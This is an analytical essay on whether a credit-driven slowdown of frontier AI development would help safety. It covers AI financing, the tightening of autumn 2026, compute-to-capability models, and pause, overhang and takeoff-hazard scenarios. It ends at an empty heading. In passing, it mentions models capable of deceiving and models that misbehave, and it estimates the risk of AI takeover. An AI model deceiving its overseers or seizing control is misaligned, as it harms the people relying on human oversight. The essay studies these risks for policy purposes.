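# Would an AI slowdown caused by a shortage of capital serve safety goals?

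## Two ways AI development can slow down

Frontier AI development means training the most capable AI models of the day. A few companies do most of it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. It can slow down because lenders and investors stop funding it, or because the companies or governments decide to hold it back, since they think AI is growing more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it.

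People worried about AI risk have asked for a deliberate slowdown since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on the largest training runs. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed another letter, asking the US government to help build the means to control the pace of development. A collapse in AI investment would also slow development, without anyone having to negotiate or vote for it. Whether it would be as good for safety depends on how the shortage of money affects chips, research and competition, and on what happens when investment returns.

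### Why frontier AI needs so much money

The main expense is compute: specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. The economist Li Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. OpenAI is the clearest example of this growth because it is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Its computing power rose even faster, roughly 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, around three times its 2025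 budget.

An AI developer divides its compute among three uses, which compete for the same chips. The first is inference, which means running finished models for customers, for example to answer questions or write code. The second is capability research, which includes training more powerful models and running experiments to find better techniques. The third is safety research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the other half for research and training.

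The big training run that produces a named model accounts for a small share of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at about 10 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and at 12 and 23 percent for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is only three companies, and the shares measure dollars rather than calculations performed. The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A developer that postpones its next big run can therefore go on experimenting, and one that has to save money can choose which of these activities to cut.

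Nearly all this spending comes before the revenue that might repay it, because chips and data centers are capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets) that must be financed years before customers pay to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it partly from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can fund a lot of construction from their own profits) and partly from neoclouds (newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that usually buy AI chips with borrowed money). Outside capital therefore enters at two points, with investors funding the developers that pay the rent and lenders funding many of the companies that own the hardware.

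*The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reports that debt now pays for a third of AI capital expenditure. It cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, through 2030, AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If the forecast is roughly right, AI revenue will not cover the expansion, and the rest must come from other lines of business, shareholders or lenders.

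Anthropic is the best counterexample, but only a partial one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the company's filing to go public, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can survive a bad year in the credit markets. But Anthropic had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, six times its cash, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors put in more.

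Investors' money also puts pressure on developers to move fast. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), Mills describes developers preparing to go public at enormous valuations, which they can justify only by releasing better and better models. This pressure is one reason a developer with safety concerns may find it hard to slow down alone while capital is plentiful.

### Credit-induced slowdown, deliberate pause and pacing

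A credit-induced slowdown is a slowing of AI development that nobody chose, caused by loans and investment becoming more expensive or scarcer. Lenders base their decisions on the chances of repayment, and the effect on the pace of AI is incidental. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* described how this might happen. OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on their backers continuing to invest, while the big technology companies had large reserves of their own. A crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) relative to forecasts, since almost none of them allow for a collapse in investment. The article also noted that a company with enough cash and conviction could buy compute at a fraction of its cost after the crash and speed up its own research.

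A deliberate pause is a decision by companies or governments to stop or slow frontier development for safety reasons. The simplest design is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It proposes, as a stopgap, that the government require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money from existing models but would have no compute left to train new ones. The paper acknowledges that companies could still generate training data in advance and store it, and that human researchers would still find ways to run models more efficiently.

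Even people who agree that AI development is too fast disagree about whether to pause it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

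Pacing limits how fast the AI frontier advances without stopping it, as a pause would. Lifland's broader definition in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), intervening to delay the date at which AI of a given capability appears, would also cover a pause. Leicht usefully separates the two in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He regards a pause as a halt from which development may resume in a worse position, and pacing as an ongoing ability to choose the speed of development. He distinguishes three ways to pace development: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and direct limits on how much progress a developer may make at a time.

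Limits on AI development can be roughly compared by the share of compute they leave for capability research. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed uses half its compute for this research. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose a cap of 15 percent in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). As an example of a rule milder than its pause, the AI Futures Project describes reserving 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent. A full pause leaves none. A shortage of capital reduces total compute, or slows its growth, but it doesn't set the share for capability research, because each company still decides how to divide the compute it has.

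Both kinds of slowdown were visible in autumn 2026. *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that lenders were growing fearful and exasperated about AI projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model in order to improve security and alignment.

### What a slowdown is supposed to achieve

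Advocates of slowing down want time for particular kinds of work. The first is research on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. He did not think so in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

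Evaluation and security also take time. Outside evaluators have to test a model, and increasingly the process that produced it, before anyone can rely on a developer's assurances. Developers have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. Defenders elsewhere have to fix the software that a new model can break into. In Leicht's example, releasing models step by step and learning from each release stops working if a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, appears while defenders are still dealing with the original.

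Laws and international agreements also take time. If a legislature takes longer to pass a bill than developers take to produce a new generation of models, it will always be regulating the previous generation. Treaties take longer still, and they matter because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

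People disagree about how much time all this requires, and therefore about how much a given delay would help. Amodei thinks a year or two would help substantially. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the most rapid phase of AI-driven AI research by about a year. They think that most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

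Delay can also do harm if nobody uses it. Gan shows why using the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If the monthly hazards over some period add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

Gan separates two sources of this danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates for as long as the model is there. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. If the same progress takes twice as many months and nobody learns anything in the meantime, the step hazard is unchanged and the state hazard doubles. If the whole monthly hazard of 0.01 in the example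 is state hazard, a second year raises *H* to 0.24 and the probability to about 21 percent. Researchers would have to halve the monthly hazard from the start just to make the slow route as safe as the fast one.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research can reduce the hazard. In Gan's scenario, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than on data, a developer that gave all its compute to safety research would halve the hazard in 2.9 months. If the research were half as productive, halving the hazard would take nearly six months. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on the safety work done during it, and a shortage of money could easily shrink that work as well as AI development.

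### How to judge a slowdown

A slowdown can also end in a burst of progress that cancels some of the time gained. AI improves through better algorithms and through more or better hardware, and either can advance faster than the other.

A hardware overhang is compute that accumulates while AI development slows and allows a fast jump when development resumes. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* used the term in a related sense, for a situation where enough chips already exist to run many powerful AI systems when somebody first writes the software.

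An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better methods that developers lack the compute to apply at full scale. Once they get the compute, capability can jump without any new discovery.

Seven questions follow, and they apply equally to a slowdown that somebody chose and to one that nobody did.

1. What happens to compute? Construction may continue while progress slows, which builds up a hardware overhang, or it may stop and leave stranded assets, data centers and chips that can no longer earn back what they cost.
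2. Do algorithms keep improving? Scarce compute pushes researchers toward efficient methods, as Epoch AI observes, yet they often need a great deal of compute to find out whether a method works at scale.
3. Which developers slow first? If the more careful ones stop and the rest carry on, the frontier may pass into worse hands.
4. When does the delay come? The AI Futures Project argues that time gained late, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research, is worth more than time gained early.
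5. What do companies and funders do with the time? They can spend it on alignment, security and evaluation, or on staying solvent.
6. What ends the slowdown? A deliberate pause can have an exit criterion, a condition that developers must meet before they resume. A credit-induced slowdown ends when capital returns, perhaps with rebound scaling, a rapid return to larger training runs.
7. What does the public come to believe? A developer that stops on safety grounds tells people that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. After a crash, many may conclude that it was never as powerful as its makers claimed, and that the warnings were part of the sales pitch.

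## How a shortage of capital slows AI progress

When credit becomes more expensive, some data centers and chip purchases become unprofitable, and companies postpone or cancel them. A year or two later, frontier developers have fewer chips to rent than they would have had, so their new models improve more slowly, though existing models get no worse. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), who heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, thinks credit may determine the pace of AI.

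By early December 2026, loans had become more expensive and several companies had shelved or reduced their borrowing. If this slows AI, the slowdown will probably appear in chips and models in 2027 and 2028.

### From expensive loans to fewer chips

The interest rate on a corporate bond is the rate on a safe government bond plus a credit spread, which compensates lenders for the risk of default. Both parts rose for AI companies in 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* that the Iran war and oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years by October, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring down inflation.

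A few percentage points of interest can decide whether a neocloud goes ahead with a project. Suppose it borrows $1 billion for chips and repays the loan in equal annual installments over five years. It pays about $250 million a year at 8 percent interest and about $298 million at 15 percent, so the chips have to earn 19 percent more to cover the loan. If its customers have already signed contracts at fixed prices, the extra payment comes out of its profit, and a project with a thin margin is no longer worth starting.

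A rise in borrowing costs of the size seen in 2026 hardly affects hyperscalers. The spread on their ten-year debt widened by about half a percentage point between January and early November, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). They had borrowed $296 billion by then, and an extra half point on all of it would cost roughly $1.5 billion a year. Amazon alone spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the quarter that ended in September, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026).

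Lenders who still believe in AI may also turn down sound projects because they have already lent too much to similar ones. Banks and funds limit how much they lend to any one industry, and by autumn many were close to their limits. A finance lawyer told Reuters that debt investors' books were full. At JPMorgan Chase, the category of property loans that includes data centers had grown from 8 to 12 percent of commercial real estate lending in three years. AI companies' share of the main index of investment-grade corporate bonds rose from 2.73 percent at the start of 2025 to 5.14 percent in late October 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026).

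A shortage of capital doesn't remove chips that are already running. How soon a lost loan reduces computing capacity depends on what the loan was for. A company that planned to fill a finished building with chips may have less compute within months than it otherwise would have. A company that can't pay for a new site, including land and a power connection, loses capacity it would have had several years later. For the industry as a whole, one to two years is a reasonable but rough rule of thumb for the delay.

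A shortage of capital can affect a frontier developer sooner, because a developer that fails to raise money from investors may have to give up some of the compute it rents. Another tenant then rents those chips, so the shortage changes who does the research before it changes the world's total compute.

### The tightening of autumn 2026

In August 2026 money for data centers was expensive but plentiful. QTS, a data center operator backed by the investment firm Blackstone, sold $3.9 billion of five-year bonds to pay for a site in Georgia linked to Microsoft. Investors ordered about $23 billion of the bonds, six times what was on offer, while the average for highly rated bonds that year was 3.8 times. QTS still had to pay 7.228 percent, closer to junk bond rates, as Bao Yilong reported in *科技基建融资代价高昂*.

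Investors became more selective in September. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described cautious demand for AI companies' bonds but strong bidding for those of banks and industrial firms. Worldwide AI-related debt issuance fell about 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by Mills. Large borrowers can choose when to issue debt, so comparing two months exaggerates any change in the trend.

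The trouble was most visible at CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. In October, the yield on its debt rose above 15 percent and its shares fell 15.5 percent, then recovered after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company. Mills also reports that about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data center campus had become stressed, and that Firmus, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, had shelved plans to sell shares at a valuation above $30 billion. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit.

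CoreWeave's 15 percent was the yield for investors buying its existing debt, and new loans secured on chips or customer contracts can cost less. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist whom Ma quotes, pointed out that investors had singled out CoreWeave's unsecured debt, which is among the riskiest in the AI build-out. Huang said CoreWeave's cost of capital was actually falling, though Nvidia supplies the company and owns shares in it.

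The November midterm elections worsened the shortage. Democrats won control of Congress, and investors expected closer oversight of data centers. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value. Anonymous banking and credit sources told Reuters that banks eager to finance AI projects a few weeks earlier were now telling people in the market they were reluctant to do more, even with guarantees from companies such as Anthropic and Google.

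A week later, QTS tried to borrow again. It hoped to raise about $800 million from private investors but settled for $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026). Some investors thought the interest rate was too low, and others already held as much QTS debt as they could. Blackstone could have offered a higher rate but preferred a smaller sale, because a high rate would have given investors a reason to demand the same on its other borrowing.

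QTS lost no data center over this, although it looks like the first stage of a slowdown. The company wanted the money to refinance an existing bank loan, which can stay in place. Nebius, another neocloud, dropped plans for a high-yield bond in October, but that month it also took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup for data centers and chips. A shelved deal reduces future compute only if the borrower can't get the money elsewhere and gives up a project as a result.

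In Asia, American policy was part of the cause. Banks were holding up large loans for data centers because new US restrictions on AI chips might hurt their customers, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026). Lenders had provided more than $49 billion to data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region since 2023. Governments can evidently cause a slowdown through credit without meaning to, because lenders react to the prospect of a rule before anyone has to comply with it.

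### How much money was still available

The largest companies kept borrowing throughout. MarketWatch reports that Goldman Sachs counted another $67 billion of hyperscaler debt between late October and November 5, nearly three times what all AI companies together had borrowed in September. This brought the 2026 total to $296 billion, already above the $250 billion the bank had forecast for the year. Goldman expected $440 billion in 2027 according to MarketWatch, or $420 billion according to Reuters.

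Industry-wide totals differ because they count different things. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compares the $599 billion estimate with a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion, which leaves out some private placements. By either measure, September was a poor month in a year of very heavy borrowing.

Hyperscalers now also depend on credit markets more than their reputation suggests. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon spent about $35 billion more on property and equipment than the $42.4 billion its operations brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $9.1 billion more than it took in, according to Moltzen. Both could cut spending to what their profits cover, but then they couldn't keep building at the present rate, so a long shortage of capital would eventually slow them too.

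Rating agencies didn't expect a shortage of capital in 2027. Fitch still called the US credit outlook broadly benign in late October, according to Times of Oman's *US credit outlook remains broadly benign despite higher rates, AI funding risks* (2026). Moody's was gloomier and expected higher financing costs to weaken credit conditions worldwide, according to Business Standard's *Higher financing costs to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026).

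In the most recent forecast, dated December 4, S&P Global Ratings (2026) expected investors to want more compensation for risk in 2027. But it also expected enough investor demand to finance AI infrastructure, as EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) explains. Weaker borrowers would pay more and lose access to the market sooner. The six largest hyperscalers could invest more than $1.4 trillion in 2027. The $500 million that QTS failed to raise is less than 0.04 percent of that sum.

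In early December 2026, credit was more expensive for everyone in AI and scarce for the riskiest borrowers, but not yet scarce enough to reduce the industry's total compute by much. Credit spreads across the broader market were still unusually narrow, according to S&P, so they could still widen a lot.

### A model of compute and capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most explicit estimate of what would happen to AI if the squeeze got worse and compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

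The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon *Y* depend on training compute *C* and on the quality of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Here *A* multiplies training compute, so if researchers double *A*, the effect is the same as doubling the compute. *F* can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>

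*E* is the compute researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much faster they progress when they have more of it. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the same percentage improvement takes more and more experiments.

The rest follows from looking at growth rates, written *g*. The growth of the time horizon is

*g<sub>Y</sub>* = ε (*g<sub>C</sub>* + *g<sub>A</sub>*)

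where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. According to the second equation, *g<sub>A</sub>* is proportional to *A*<sup>−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>. It can hold steady only if the growth of experiments exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires λ*g<sub>E</sub>* = β*g<sub>A</sub>*. Algorithms therefore settle at a growth rate of (λ/β)*g<sub>E</sub>*. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate *g<sub>R</sub>*, and

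*g<sub>Y</sub>* = ε (1 + λ/β) *g<sub>R</sub>*

From 2019 to 2025, time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the ratio between those rates was also roughly constant. If that ratio holds, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which implies that the time horizon grew about 0.89 times as fast as compute.

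In the model, the rate of AI progress depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much there is. If a developer's compute used to double every year and now doubles every two years, its progress is half as fast, even though it has more chips than ever. A shortage of capital can therefore slow progress even if every existing data center keeps running.

### How well the evidence supports it

Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory's claim that ε is constant. They needed models that differed in training compute but used the same algorithms, and chose two families with openly available weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If ε is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

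A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same data, which left the largest with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages make it seem. The test covered only two model families, and the team inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also doesn't address the second equation, on which the link between experiments and better algorithms depends. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but don't regard them as decisive.

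In the basic model, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by 50 percent. If progress also depends on researchers, the cut would be about 45 percent, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing by 60 percent a year. A company short of money would probably also hire more slowly, which would bring the figure back toward 50 percent.

The assumption of fixed shares looks weaker in a credit squeeze. Final training runs take a small share of research compute spending, but in the equations training compute accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in time horizon. A developer could save money by holding its big runs at their present size while its experiments keep growing. Its total research compute would grow almost as fast as before, but its progress would slow by about half.

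Developers can also move compute between research and customers. Suppose a company's total compute grows by 50 percent in a year when it would normally have doubled. If the company raises research's share from 50 to 60 percent, its research compute still grows by 80 percent. It can do this only for a while, and at the expense of revenue, which is hard to give up when investors are nervous.

The proportional rule describes where growth settles, but growth can take time to get there. Near the steady state, half of the remaining adjustment takes ln 2/(λ*g<sub>E</sub>*) years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this has been only months, because compute has grown so fast. The adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly. If compute stopped growing, the rule would predict no progress, but the second equation implies that algorithms would keep improving for years at a declining rate.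 The rule is therefore more reliable for a mild squeeze than for a crash.

### How long the delays might be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computation each dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028, then more slowly.

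AI would then reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, one-month tasks would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because models reach any given task length later at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so more of the progress would come after compute growth slows. Longer tasks would be delayed more for the same reason.

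If the largest models in the test fell below the line because extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delays would be much longer. Fitting a curve to those points raises the estimated delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

These dates are not a forecast of what a credit squeeze would do. OpenAI made its projections when it expected to keep raising money, and the slowdown in them begins only in 2028. A bust could come earlier and cause a larger slowdown. The proportional rule is more useful because anyone can apply it to a different path for compute.

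Suppose compute growth halves, so that the doubling time for task length rises from seven months to fourteen. Going from 8-hour tasks (a working day) to 167-hour tasks (a working month) takes log<sub>2</sub>(167/8), or about 4.4, doublings. That would take 31 months at the old rate and 61 at the new one.

The delay depends heavily on the doubling time, and the seven-month figure covers only 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon doubled every four months instead, the same progress would take 18 months at full speed and 35 at half speed, and the delay would shrink from 31 months to 18.

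This also assumes that progress slows at once. If lost loans take 18 months to affect research compute, developers continue at full speed until then:

| Doubling time before the slowdown | No slowdown | Slowdown begins at once | Slowdown begins after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 months | 61 months | 43 months |
| 4 months | 18 months | 35 months | 18 months |

The lag reduces the delay from 31 months to about 13 if the doubling time is seven months. If the doubling time is four months, there is no delay, because models reach one-month tasks just before the compute shortage begins. The faster AI is advancing when credit tightens, the more progress it can make on chips companies have already bought.

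### If AI can do the research

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude from their model a software-only takeoff, a possibility that matters a great deal to people worried about AI risk. In this scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving algorithms, better algorithms make them better researchers, and progress accelerates even without more chips. This can't happen in the paper's model because algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so even a million excellent AI researchers would make no difference without more compute for experiments.

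It is unclear whether that is realistic. Researchers need large experiments to test some ideas, but others take little compute, and better researchers might waste less of it. The version of the model that includes labor gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If AI models count as researchers and the amount of their labor grows tenfold a year, the estimates for OpenAI imply that this would eventually sustain a little over half of the 2019–2025 rate of progress with no growth in compute. Progress could be faster still if the AI researchers also got better as they worked.

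A shortage of capital slows AI most while compute is the main constraint. It has less effect as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when many advocates of a deliberate pause most want development to slow. If a software-only takeoff began within the next year or two, it might be over before companies' failure to get loans in autumn 2026 affected the supply of chips.

### Why strong model scores say little about credit

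Model scores were still rising fast in November 2026, two months after the low point in debt issuance. Companies had arranged the money for most of the chips behind those models in 2025 or earlier, when lenders were enthusiastic, so the rise doesn't show that AI can progress without credit. With a lag of one to two years, the shortage of loans in September 2026 would reduce the supply of chips between September 2027 and September 2028. Developers then need time to run experiments and train models, so the effect on scores would come later still.

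Tight credit in autumn 2026 would be an unlikely cause of a disappointing new model in early 2027, though it will be tempting to blame it. Credit could have an effect that soon if a developer had run short of cash and given up compute that it was renting.

Chip orders and decisions to start or cancel data centers should reveal a slowdown much earlier than model scores do. In October 2026, Ma notes, the earnings of chip suppliers such as TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, still pointed to strong demand. If lenders resume lending by spring 2027, builders may make up most of the delay before any developer runs short of chips. But if lenders stay away for two years, compute will grow more slowly for about two years, starting when already financed projects are complete.

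## What happens to computing capacity while progress is held back

A shortage of capital slows the installation of new chips, while researchers keep working with the chips they have. During a deliberate pause, computing capacity can keep growing. If a government bans the training of stronger models but lets builders finish their data centers, developers will have much more compute when the pause ends and may then advance faster than before. The risk of this hardware overhang is one of the main objections to pausing AI.

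A slowdown caused by a credit shortage mostly avoids the buildup of compute that could speed up progress after a deliberate pause. Developers that couldn't get chips during a bust don't have them when it ends, and building more takes a year or two. The size of this advantage depends on how fast compute grows during a deliberate pause, how much extra compute speeds up research, and whether anyone limits how quickly development resumes.

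### A model of the takeoff period

Gan models the period in which AI takes over AI research. The period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a developer's software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A capability index *F* rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, which takes 18 months at full speed.

A developer's compute *K* grows at a steady rate *G*:

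*K*(*t*) = *K*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*Gt*</sup>

The developer divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed their shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Capability then advances at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) (*xK*)<sup>ε</sup>

where *x* is the share for capability research, so *xK* is the compute it receives. The elasticity ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, which means that a developer needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. The function φ(*F*) represents the help that researchers get from AI. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. Compute also grows eightfold in the 18 months, so the overall speed rises 28-fold, and the developer covers the second half of the index in the last three months.

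The calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the elasticity.

### The replay identity

Suppose a developer stops capability research for τ months at the start of the period, and its compute keeps growing. When it has been back at work for *u* months, its compute is

*K*(τ + *u*) = *K*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*G*(τ + *u*)</sup> = *e*<sup>*G*τ</sup>*K*(*u*)

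This is *e*<sup>*G*τ</sup> times what it would have had at the same stage without the pause. If the developer now lowers its research share from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*G*τ</sup>, the two factors cancel:

*x*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*G*τ</sup>*K*(τ + *u*) = *x*<sub>0</sub>*K*(*u*)

The late developer starts from the same capability and has the same research compute at every stage, so it repeats the original path and reaches each milestone exactly τ months late. Gan calls this the replay identity. It holds for any elasticity and any φ, so it is more robust than the rest of the calibration.

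If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year. A developer that would originally have needed half of its compute to repeat the path therefore needs only one eighth if it starts a year late. It needs about 35 percent if compute doubles every 24 months, and still half if compute doesn't grow.

### Restarting without restraint

A developer may restart less gently. Suppose its compute quadruples during a year's pause, and it then puts half of that compute into capability research, the same share as before. It now has four times the research compute it had when it stopped, and with an elasticity of one half it advances 4<sup>1/2</sup> = 2 times as fast as before the pause.

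The extra compute that accumulates during a pause lets a developer make up much of the lost time afterward. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months. The developer's speed advantage shrinks because it reaches each successive milestone with less delay, and so with less extra compute. At the final milestone, it is about 35 percent faster than a developer that never paused was at that point.

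The catch-up is much weaker when compute grows slowly. The delays below use Gan's formula for a one-year pause at the start and assume that the period would take 18 months without the pause, whatever the growth rate.

| Compute doubles every | Compute after one year | Research share needed to repeat the path | Initial speed if research gets half again | Delay at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
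| 6 months | 4 times | 12.5% | 2 times | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 2 times | 25% | 1.4 times | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 35% | 1.2 times | 9.4 months |
| No growth | unchanged | 50% | unchanged | 12 months |

OpenAI's computing power has recently grown roughly fourfold a year, which fits the first row. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lower figure of 2.2 times a year, but that measures the dollar value of the company's compute, and a dollar buys more computing power every year. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to bring new compute into use. If so, compute would build up more slowly during a pause a few years from now than Gan's scenario implies.

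It is less clear that a faster restart is more dangerous. In Gan's model, it reduces the risk because the developer spends less time with each dangerous AI model before moving to the next. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70 percent. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the probability, because the developer would spend the year with a more dangerous AI model.

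That result depends on Gan's assumption that the monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, so going faster doesn't change the total hazard. If the monthly hazard rose with the square of the speed, going twice as fast would double the total. Gan acknowledges that a faster restart could add risk in such a case. Nobody has measured the relationship, but the hazard could plausibly rise more than proportionally, because testing a model and fixing the problems found take time that extra chips can't fully replace.

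### Stopping the chips instead of the research

Gan treats the growth of compute as given and doesn't study a credit squeeze. But the same equation shows what would happen if chip installation stopped for the first 12 months while research continued on half of the existing compute. Suppose that compute then grows at its old rate again, without making up the lost year:

| What stops for the first 12 months | End of the takeoff period | Speed at the final milestone, compared with no interruption |
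|---|---|---|
| Nothing | month 18 | same |
| Capability research | month 23 | 35% faster |
| Chip installation | month 25 | 25% slower |
| Both | month 30 | same |

In Gan's scenario, a year without new chips delays the end by about seven months, which is a longer delay than a year without research causes. It also slows the final stage, where most of the scenario's danger lies, while the research pause speeds that stage up. On this comparison, halting chip installation looks better for safety than a badly designed pause.

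However, the lag between lost loans and missing chips weakens the effect of a credit squeeze. If lenders withdrew on the first day of the takeoff period and chip installation stopped 12 months later, takeoff would end only about one month late. A research pause that began in month 12 would take effect at once and delay the end by about nine months, because the extra compute would have little time to make up for it. So if takeoff is as fast as in Gan's scenario, a credit squeeze has to begin well before takeoff to help much.

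The comparison also makes a credit squeeze look better than it is by assuming that installation stops completely. The squeeze of autumn 2026 was far less severe than that. A bust can also transfer existing chips to new owners if bankrupt owners have to sell them.

### Would builders keep building during a pause?

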